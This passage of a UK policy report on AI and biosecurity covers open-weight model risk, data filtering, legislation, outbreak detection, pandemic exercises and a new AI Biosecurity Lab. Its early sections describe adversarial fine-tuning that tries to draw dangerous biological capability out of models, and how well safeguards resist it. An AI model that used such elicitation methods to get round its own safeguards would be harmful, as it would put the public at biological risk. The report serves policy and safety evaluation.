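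Critics reply that a company can fix a closed model's safeguards within days of discovering a dangerous ability, but the developer of an open model has to get them right before release. The benefits of openness are also mostly unrelated to advanced virology, so an open model could lack that knowledge and still be useful to nearly everyone.

Much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what people could already do with other models and the internet. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better than existing open models, so the company judged the release acceptable.

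This is a good test because it measures what a determined user could turn the model into. But judging each release against existing models could let the total risk rise a lot if every developer adds only a little danger, since each release can still look acceptable. A fixed comparison, like the one in OpenAI's own threshold, would reveal the accumulated change.

Removing dangerous material from training data might make open models safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers including AISI staff filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) of such material, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. This is some of the best evidence that an open model can have a lasting safeguard. However, the leading models are many times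 larger and might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Models can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies later.

A ban on open-weight models would be a poor choice for the UK. It would deprive British researchers of useful tools, while people with bad intentions could still download the models from abroad. A more proportionate policy would be to expect developers of the most capable open models to filter their training data and run a test like OpenAI's before release. The UK could require this only of companies with a UK presence, so it would need other governments, including China's, to impose the same requirements.

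### Whether the UK will legislate

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. When the UK government addressed AI and biology in July 2026, it promised only to scope options for a law.

Ministers can fulfil this promise without even drafting a law. Its wording also does not specify whether the rules would apply to general language models, specialised biological tools, DNA suppliers or some combination. The promise dates from the last days of Starmer's government, so it is weak evidence of how much Burnham's ministers prioritise it.

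They have said little more in public. The options Bloomberg reported in August concerned DNA customers and genetic datasets, and did not include a power to stop the release of a language model. McCallum's speech may have increased the pressure to act, but setting up an assessment centre is not a commitment to legislate. A law on DNA orders or genetic data therefore looks more likely in the near future than one on language models.

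The main argument for binding rules is that companies can abandon voluntary ones when they become inconvenient. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers. It would also give AISI access to developers that refuse to cooperate, whose models may well be the ones that most need testing.

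A law could also improve the reporting of misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. MI5 would understand the threat better if every large developer had to report credible attempts at biological misuse. The threshold for reporting would need to be high, because companies afraid of penalties might otherwise send officials thousands of harmless conversations between scientists and chatbots.

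Opponents can reasonably argue that the science is moving too quickly for Parliament. Anthropic's repeated revisions show how soon a definition can look wrong, and a badly written law could force companies to spend money on tests that no longer reveal much. The UK is also a fairly small market, so developers could respond to unusual rules by releasing models there late or not at all. That would hurt British hospitals and laboratories more than a determined attacker, who could use a foreign model. Companies might also tell AISI only what the law required.

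The UK does have some leverage, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the other leading companies sell to British customers. It could also copy rules that the companies already follow elsewhere:

| Rules | What developers must do about biological misuse | Whether officials can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK arrangements | Nothing specific in law, though several companies let AISI test their models | No |
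| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | They can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | No |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Take part in a federal testing programme before release | Release would be illegal for developers that did not take part |

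The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the Act, or comply another way. The code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, must assess. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

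California's law requires much less, mainly that companies publish their plans and follow them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in the table in September 2025. Other bills in Congress would also let federal officials stop dangerous models, but none has become law.

A narrow British law seems better than the present arrangement or a general licensing system. It could require the largest developers to give AISI access to models before release, keep safeguards on models whose biological capabilities exceed a set threshold, and report credible misuse. Most leading companies already do some version of this, so the extra cost should be modest. A power to block releases is harder to justify while tests leave so much doubt about real-world danger. A power to delay a release for a short, fixed period, with a right of appeal, would let AISI finish an investigation without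 giving officials an indefinite veto. Parliament could leave the threshold to secondary legislation, which ministers can update much faster than an Act.

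## Detecting and responding to outbreaks, and what AI adds

Laws and safeguards can make an attack or a laboratory accident less likely, but they cannot stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a person. The harm from an outbreak depends heavily on how soon people notice it and act. AI can greatly speed up some parts of detection and response, but hardly speeds up others.

### From the first case to a vaccine

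Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches a British city. The first people it infects feel well for a few days and pass it on. Most then have something like a cold and never see a doctor. When somebody becomes ill enough to go to hospital, doctors test for the usual causes and find nothing, and they may not look further until several similar patients have arrived. Scientists then have to identify the virus, officials have to decide how dangerous it is, and laboratories need a test they can make in large numbers, all long before a vaccine is ready.

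| Stage | What takes the time | What the UK is doing about it |
|---|---|---|
| First infection to first hospital patient | Incubation, and mild cases that nobody reports | Testing sewage |
| Hospital patient to identified pathogen | Doctors test for one suspect after another | Metagenomic sequencing |
| Identified pathogen to decision | Incomplete data, and reluctance to act on it | Biothreats Radar, national exercises |
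| Decision to control measures | Shortages of tests, staff and protective equipment | Stockpiles, reserve laboratories |
| Pathogen's genome to approved vaccine | Trials and manufacture | 100 Days Mission, Moderna's factory |
| Approved vaccine to protected population | Delivering millions of doses | Plans to mobilise staff |

The UK lost much of its time in early 2020 at the third stage, after scientists had published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January. Earlier detection would have helped little, because ministers were slow to act on what they already knew. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Heather Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". By then all four governments in the UK knew that the virus could infect up to 80 per cent of the population in the worst case, and it had become clear that the test and trace system was inadequate. The governments'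 failure to act made a national lockdown more likely.

### What a week's warning is worth

If infections double every *d* days, a week multiplies them by 2^(7/*d*):

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 4 times | 256 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 16 times |
| 14 days | 1.4 times | 4 times |

At the fastest of these rates, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches 256 infections after four weeks and 1,024 after five. If health officials have enough staff to trace the contacts of 500 people, they can try to contain the outbreak if they are warned after four weeks, but five weeks is too late.

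If containment fails but the response is strong enough to make the outbreak shrink, the number of later cases is roughly proportional to the number of people infected when the response starts. In this example, acting a week earlier would prevent about three-quarters of those later cases. If the response only slows the outbreak, many of the people who avoid infection at first will catch the disease later, and the main benefit of acting earlier is more time to prepare hospitals and vaccines.

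### Finding a pathogen nobody was looking for

An ordinary genetic test looks for a sequence chosen in advance, so it can only find a pathogen that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software then sets aside the patient's own DNA and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. The method can find an infection that nobody had considered, and it may detect a new or engineered virus if part of the genome resembles that of a known organism.

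The 18 NHS sites that use metagenomics for severe lung infections make a diagnosis in seven hours on average, 41 to 65 hours sooner than with standard tests. If infections double every 3.5 days, they grow by about 40 to 70 per cent in the time saved, so the faster diagnosis is valuable, but only if doctors sample one of the first patients.

UKHSA also wants to use the results to spot outbreaks nationally. Eight large hospital sites send data to its analysis platform, mSCAPE, which has processed more than 6,000 samples. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received about 900 samples, or roughly five a day, and detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90 per cent of them, according to the UK government. That figure doesn't show how often the suspected microbe caused the illness, because lungs also contain harmless microbes. The infections that winter were also mostly familiar,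 so the results are limited evidence of whether anybody would notice a new one.

Coverage matters as much as speed. Suppose 4 per cent of infected people need hospital care, as in the official pandemic scenario, and the sites test 5 per cent of those patients. The network would then sample one infected person in 500. If it tested twice as many patients, it would sample one in 250 and, on average, find the virus one doubling time earlier. Expanding from 18 sites to the planned 30 would bring detection forward by about three-quarters of a doubling time if the sites were of similar size, or about two and a half days if the doubling time were 3.5 days.

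More sensitive detection will also produce more false alarms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) accepts that acting early can mean large responses to outbreaks that never become pandemics. Officials will need to defend some of these responses as reasonable, or those handling the next outbreak may wait too long for certainty.

### Sewage, the Biothreats Radar and microbial forensics

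Sewage contains pathogens from infected people who never see a doctor, so testing it can reveal an infection earlier and more cheaply than hospital tests. British scientists have routinely checked sewage for poliovirus since 2014. UKHSA's newer system takes samples at 31 sites and looks for 12 priority pathogens, so it cannot detect any others. Officials plan to extend sampling to transport and hospitals, and UKHSA will explore testing waste from aircraft.

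Using metagenomics on sewage could remove the need for a list of pathogens to test for, but a rare virus is hard to find among the genetic material of so many harmless bacteria. If a virus accounts for one fragment in ten million and a laboratory reads 50 million fragments, it should expect to see five from the virus and will almost certainly see at least one. If the virus accounts for only one fragment in a billion, the chance of seeing any is about 5 per cent. Hospital samples will probably remain better for detecting the earliest severe cases, while sewage is better for following an infection across a town. Sewage samples also don't show who is infected or how ill they are. The UK government (2026) says in its plans for England that during a pandemic scientists need large studies of the population as well as these early-warning systems.

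The Biothreats Radar, used by 14 departments and agencies, brings these signals together. It combines data from across government with public information about human, animal and plant disease. Officials tested it during the national pandemic exercise in 2025 and used it after hantavirus broke out on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* in April 2026. In that outbreak, UKHSA sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena, and the armed forces parachuted medical help onto Tristan da Cunha, one of the most remote inhabited islands in the world.

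Ministers count the Radar's use in the hantavirus outbreak as an achievement, but they have not said whether it changed a decision or saved time. Having the same information probably helps when several departments have to act together. Publishing the time between the first report of an outbreak and the first action would show whether it does.

A network of laboratories led by Dstl does microbial forensics, which means tracing where a pathogen came from. The laboratories now share their first common analysis tool. The government commissioned £1.5 million of research that has improved scientists' ability to tell whether an organism has grown in a laboratory. The network and Canadian partners also completed a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

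The difficulty is the same as with DNA orders, because nearly all outbreaks are natural. Suppose one outbreak in 1,000 involves an engineered organism, and a tool flags every engineered organism but also 1 per cent of natural ones. About 10 in 11 flags would then be wrong. A false alarm about a DNA order wastes a reviewer's time, but a false alarm about an outbreak could lead one government to accuse another of an attack. Forensic results therefore need support from intelligence and ordinary detective work before ministers act on them.

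### What Exercise Pegasus tested

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm once it had spread. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners, and live participation ended on 5 November (UK Parliament (2025)). Ministers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

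The designers invented an enterovirus from a fictional island and kept the details secret so that participants would react as they might in a real crisis. The government deliberately tested a scenario unlike previous pandemics. This was a good choice because participants could not simply repeat the response to COVID-19 and had no immediate access to a vaccine or treatment.

The full report is due in winter 2026, and the Welsh Government expects to publish its own at about the same time. The government has already described some early findings:

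- Local organisations needed clearer guidance and a better idea of who makes which decisions.
- Departments needed to agree which workers should get protective equipment first, and who should get tests while they are scarce.
- Scientists needed to be able to develop tests for more families of pathogens.
- Public health teams and laboratories needed more everyday capacity, so that they could control an outbreak from the start.

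The first of these problems resembled one reported a few months earlier, after a smaller preparatory exercise called Solaris. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, described feedback from 17 local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency planning in each area. The forums had taken part in Solaris and complained of "inconsistent guidance" and "resource challenges".

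Exercise Pegasus is better evidence of how government would make decisions in a pandemic than of how long it could sustain a response. An exercise with three main days spread over six weeks can reveal that two departments each expect the other to lead, but not whether nurses would keep coming to work in the fifth month or whether a supplier would honour its contract when every country wanted the same masks. Officials did too little about the failings that Exercise Cygnus exposed in 2016, so the full report on Pegasus should state who is responsible for carrying out each recommendation and by when.

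### The 2026 strategy and the stockpiles

The government published its Pandemic Preparedness Strategy on 25 March 2026 to replace its 2011 influenza strategy. The biggest change is that departments must prepare for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through a carrier such as a mosquito. This responds to the inquiry's criticism that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The route matters because masks do little against a disease that mosquitoes spread, and contact tracing is very different for a sexually transmitted infection.

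The strategy is a plan for building capabilities and does not set out who would do what in a pandemic. It comes with about £1 billion for health protection during the current spending review period, and later funding depends on later reviews. That seems a reasonable price, given the expected cost of another pandemic. The corrected historical estimate puts the chance of one on the scale of COVID-19 in the next five years at roughly 4 per cent. COVID-19 cost the public finances £376 billion, so the expected cost over those five years is about £15 billion. The £1 billion would pay for itself if it cut that by 7 per cent, even without counting lives saved.

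Some of the money will pay for stocks of antibiotics, influenza antivirals, protective equipment, needles and chemicals for laboratory tests. Masks and gloves expire, so where possible the NHS will use the oldest stock in its daily work and replace it. The government also has an agreement with the manufacturer Seqirus to buy a pandemic influenza vaccine if needed. Stocks of general equipment are the safest investment because they can help against a new disease, for which no vaccine could be stored in advance.

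Testing capacity has improved too. Once UKHSA's Amplify laboratory is fully ready, it should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours, or 39,000 a day if it could run around the clock at that rate. That would be very useful for containing an early outbreak, but ministers wanted 100,000 tests a day in April 2020, so a large epidemic would still require commercial laboratories and home tests. UKHSA's new laboratories at Harlow will not be fully operational until 2038.

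The Faculty of Public Health welcomed the strategy in its *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* (2026) but thought several areas needed strengthening, starting with leadership and decisions under uncertainty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) then published a separate report on test, trace and isolate systems on 19 November, so ministers may have to revise parts of the strategy within its first year.

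### A vaccine in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which the UK promoted through the G7 in 2021, is an international effort to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months, and very little of that time was spent on design. Moderna settled the sequence for its vaccine within about two days of seeing the genome, so software that designed a similar vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time.

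Trials and manufacture took most of the remaining time. Researchers have to wait for participants to develop an immune response, and then for enough of them to catch the disease. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections to give a clear answer, and 15,000 participants receive a placebo. If 0.5 per cent of them catch the disease each month, there are 75 infections a month, and the trial takes about two months after vaccination. Researchers could shorten it by recruiting more volunteers, but not by using faster computers.

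Testing safety takes time for a similar reason. If none of 3,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That rate might be acceptable for patients who are already dying, but it is a serious risk to take with tens of millions of healthy people.

Distributing the vaccine would take more time after the 100 days. Giving one dose to 67 million people takes 134 days at half a million doses a day, a rate the UK reached on good days in 2021. Vaccinating the 15 million people at greatest risk takes 30 days, so starting with them can bring much of the benefit forward. But a country that met the 100-day target exactly would still need several months of testing, isolation and other control measures.

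The best way to save time is to do more of the work before the outbreak. Moderna's factory at Harwell makes mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. A factory can switch to a new target by changing the instructions and keeping most of the process the same. In April 2026 Moderna and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, began a late-stage trial of a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. It will involve about 4,000 adults, three-quarters of them in the UK.

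Very few of these volunteers are likely to encounter bird flu, so the trial will be better at showing whether the vaccine is safe and produces an immune response than whether it prevents disease. Even so, if a related strain started spreading between people, manufacturers and regulators would have a long head start. The UK is also funding trials that test several treatments at once and can switch to a new disease. In 2020 one such trial, RECOVERY, showed in about three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths from COVID-19.

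None of this guarantees a vaccine. HIV has infected people in the UK for more than 40 years, and researchers still have no vaccine against it.

### The AI that public health scientists already use

UKHSA has modest, practical AI tools for studying drug-resistant tuberculosis and assessing bird flu strains. Another government programme is developing models that identify where *E. coli* bacteria came from, which could help investigators trace a food poisoning outbreak. These tools mostly help scientists sort through more data than they could read themselves, and a scientist can check the result before anyone acts on it.

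A more controversial idea is to work with large technology companies on an alert system that uses AI and people's live locations. UKHSA has promised only to explore it. The system could warn contacts much faster than telephone calls, but people who disliked being tracked might turn off their phones or avoid getting tested. The agency would need to settle the privacy rules in advance, because there would be little time for debate during an emergency.

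The most ambitious British example is a University of Cambridge vaccine that ministers call the first designed entirely by AI. Vaccines usually train the immune system on proteins from particular strains. The Cambridge team wants its vaccine to protect against a whole family of viruses, including members that have mutated. It is starting with coronaviruses and also aims to target influenza and Ebola-like diseases.

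Ministers presented the vaccine as a significant step towards the 100-day goal, but did not say what stage of testing it had reached. The stage matters because many candidates produce good immune responses in animals or small trials and then fail to protect people. Until researchers have results from large human trials, "broad-spectrum" describes what they hope the vaccine will do. If it works, its greatest advantage would be that doctors could test and stockpile it before anyone knew which coronavirus would cause the next pandemic.

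### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL), an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI against biological threats. The Cabinet Office initially tasked it with detecting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It is part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative with UKHSA, APHA, Dstl and the life sciences industry. The lab will also help the medicines regulator work out how to assess AI-designed drugs.

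The figures in the announcements are easy to confuse. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives £165 million for the initiative, while the Cabinet Office describes the lab as having up to £300 million behind it. The two totals overlap:

| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Government, for the lab | £100 million | Public funding |
| Government, for surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Public funding, outside the lab |
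| OpenAI, for the lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic, for the lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the companies' share of the lab's £300 million is credits, not cash. That leaves only the £100 million of public money for the lab to spend as it likes. The credits can pay for an enormous amount of computer analysis, but not for a virologist, a laboratory or a trial. If the public money had to last five years, the lab would have £20 million a year for all three.

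Credits are also hard to value. A company normally counts them at the price it charges customers, which can be well above what it costs to provide the service. Their value to the lab depends on how much of its work AI can do, and on whether the credits expire before scientists have enough laboratory data to use them on.

Basecamp Research, a partner based in London, will provide its biological AI models and expertise. Google DeepMind, another British-based partner, will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its models, which is a weaker promise than Basecamp's.

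According to Stan, the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said what period the £100 million would cover, and it does not appear to have announced these details since. It has promised details of a scientific advisory committee and hopes to attract philanthropic money. It is unclear whether any of the £165 million overlaps with the £115 million that ministers had announced earlier in the year for defences against AI threats.

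Another gap is oversight of the lab's own dual-use research. A model that recognises dangerous new viruses may have to learn a lot about what makes a virus dangerous, so somebody will have to decide which results and models the lab can publish. UKRI's rules on misuse cover research that UKRI funds, so they may not apply to the lab. The government could close this gap cheaply by writing similar rules into the lab's grant and requiring outside review of the riskiest projects.

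### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Defenders have far more money, scientists, data and legal laboratories than any terrorist group, and they can work together openly. AI companies can also give defenders capabilities that they withhold from the public. If AI made every biologist twice as productive, nearly all the extra work would be legitimate, because nearly all biologists do legitimate work.

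Defenders must make a medical product that works in almost everyone, prove that it does, manufacture it and deliver it. An attacker with a contagious pathogen avoids the slowest parts of this work, because he needs no regulatory approval or proof of safety, and people spread the disease for him. AI might cut months from early research for both sides, but defenders would still need a minimum time for trials and distribution.

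The first mission in the government's AI for Science Strategy is to develop "trial-ready" drugs within 100 days by 2030, according to *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy*, an article by the technology trade association techUK. A trial-ready drug has not yet been shown to work in patients. The target is useful, but people may confuse it with the 100 Days Mission, which aims for finished products in the same time.

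AI could also suggest existing medicines for a new disease. This is more promising for a fast response because doctors already know a lot about their safety and factories already make them. But the RECOVERY trial found that several treatments with enthusiastic supporters did not help. If AI produces ten times as many plausible candidates, hospitals will need to test many more of them or get better at choosing which to test, so some of the money for AI would be well spent on trials.

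In the first months of an outbreak, the claim that AI favours defence looks too optimistic for vaccines. It is more plausible for detection, where analysing data is one of the delays and a warning needs no clinical trial. It is most plausible over a decade or more, if AI helps scientists develop broad vaccines and better tests that have passed their trials before an attack or natural outbreak begins. To gain that advantage, governments would have to keep paying for products that may sit in a warehouse for years.

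The answer matters more for decisions about releasing AI models than for decisions about funding the lab. Attackers may gain access to better AI whether or not Britain uses it for defence, so the lab could be worth having even if AI helped attackers more. But a developer who justifies publishing a dangerous model by its benefits for vaccines should explain how those benefits would arrive in time.

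### Relying on the companies whose models pose the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their models could help people to create biological threats, and both will supply the new lab. The main argument for working with them is that they have some of the best models, and the lab could not build comparable ones for £100 million. The public versions also often refuse to answer questions that the lab's scientists need answered, and only the companies can change that. The companies know more than anyone else about how people have tried to misuse their systems, so close cooperation could help the lab to prepare for realistic threats.

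But depending on these suppliers carries risks. The lab might hesitate to publish research that embarrassed a company whose credits its projects relied on. A company could also change its prices, withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards in the middle of an outbreak, and both main suppliers are American. Government scientists may need to analyse sensitive data on the suppliers' systems. The companies can present themselves as part of the solution for what is probably well under £200 million.

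Using several suppliers reduces some of these risks, if the lab designs its tools so that it can switch between them. The lab could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers for emergencies, even if it is less capable. Ministers should publish the main terms of the agreements, including how long the credits last and whether a supplier can see or delay the lab's findings. AISI should continue to test the same companies' models independently of the lab, because an organisation that relies on a model for its daily work is badly placed to judge whether that model is too dangerous to release.

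Another fair objection is that the companies are contributing credits rather than cash. Chemical companies usually have to clean up their pollution with money, not their own products. If AI companies add to biological risk, ministers could ask them for cash that UKHSA could spend on hospital sequencing, protective equipment or trials. Voluntary credits are better than nothing and were presumably much easier to negotiate, but they direct help towards the stages of an outbreak where computing is useful and leave taxpayers to pay for the rest.
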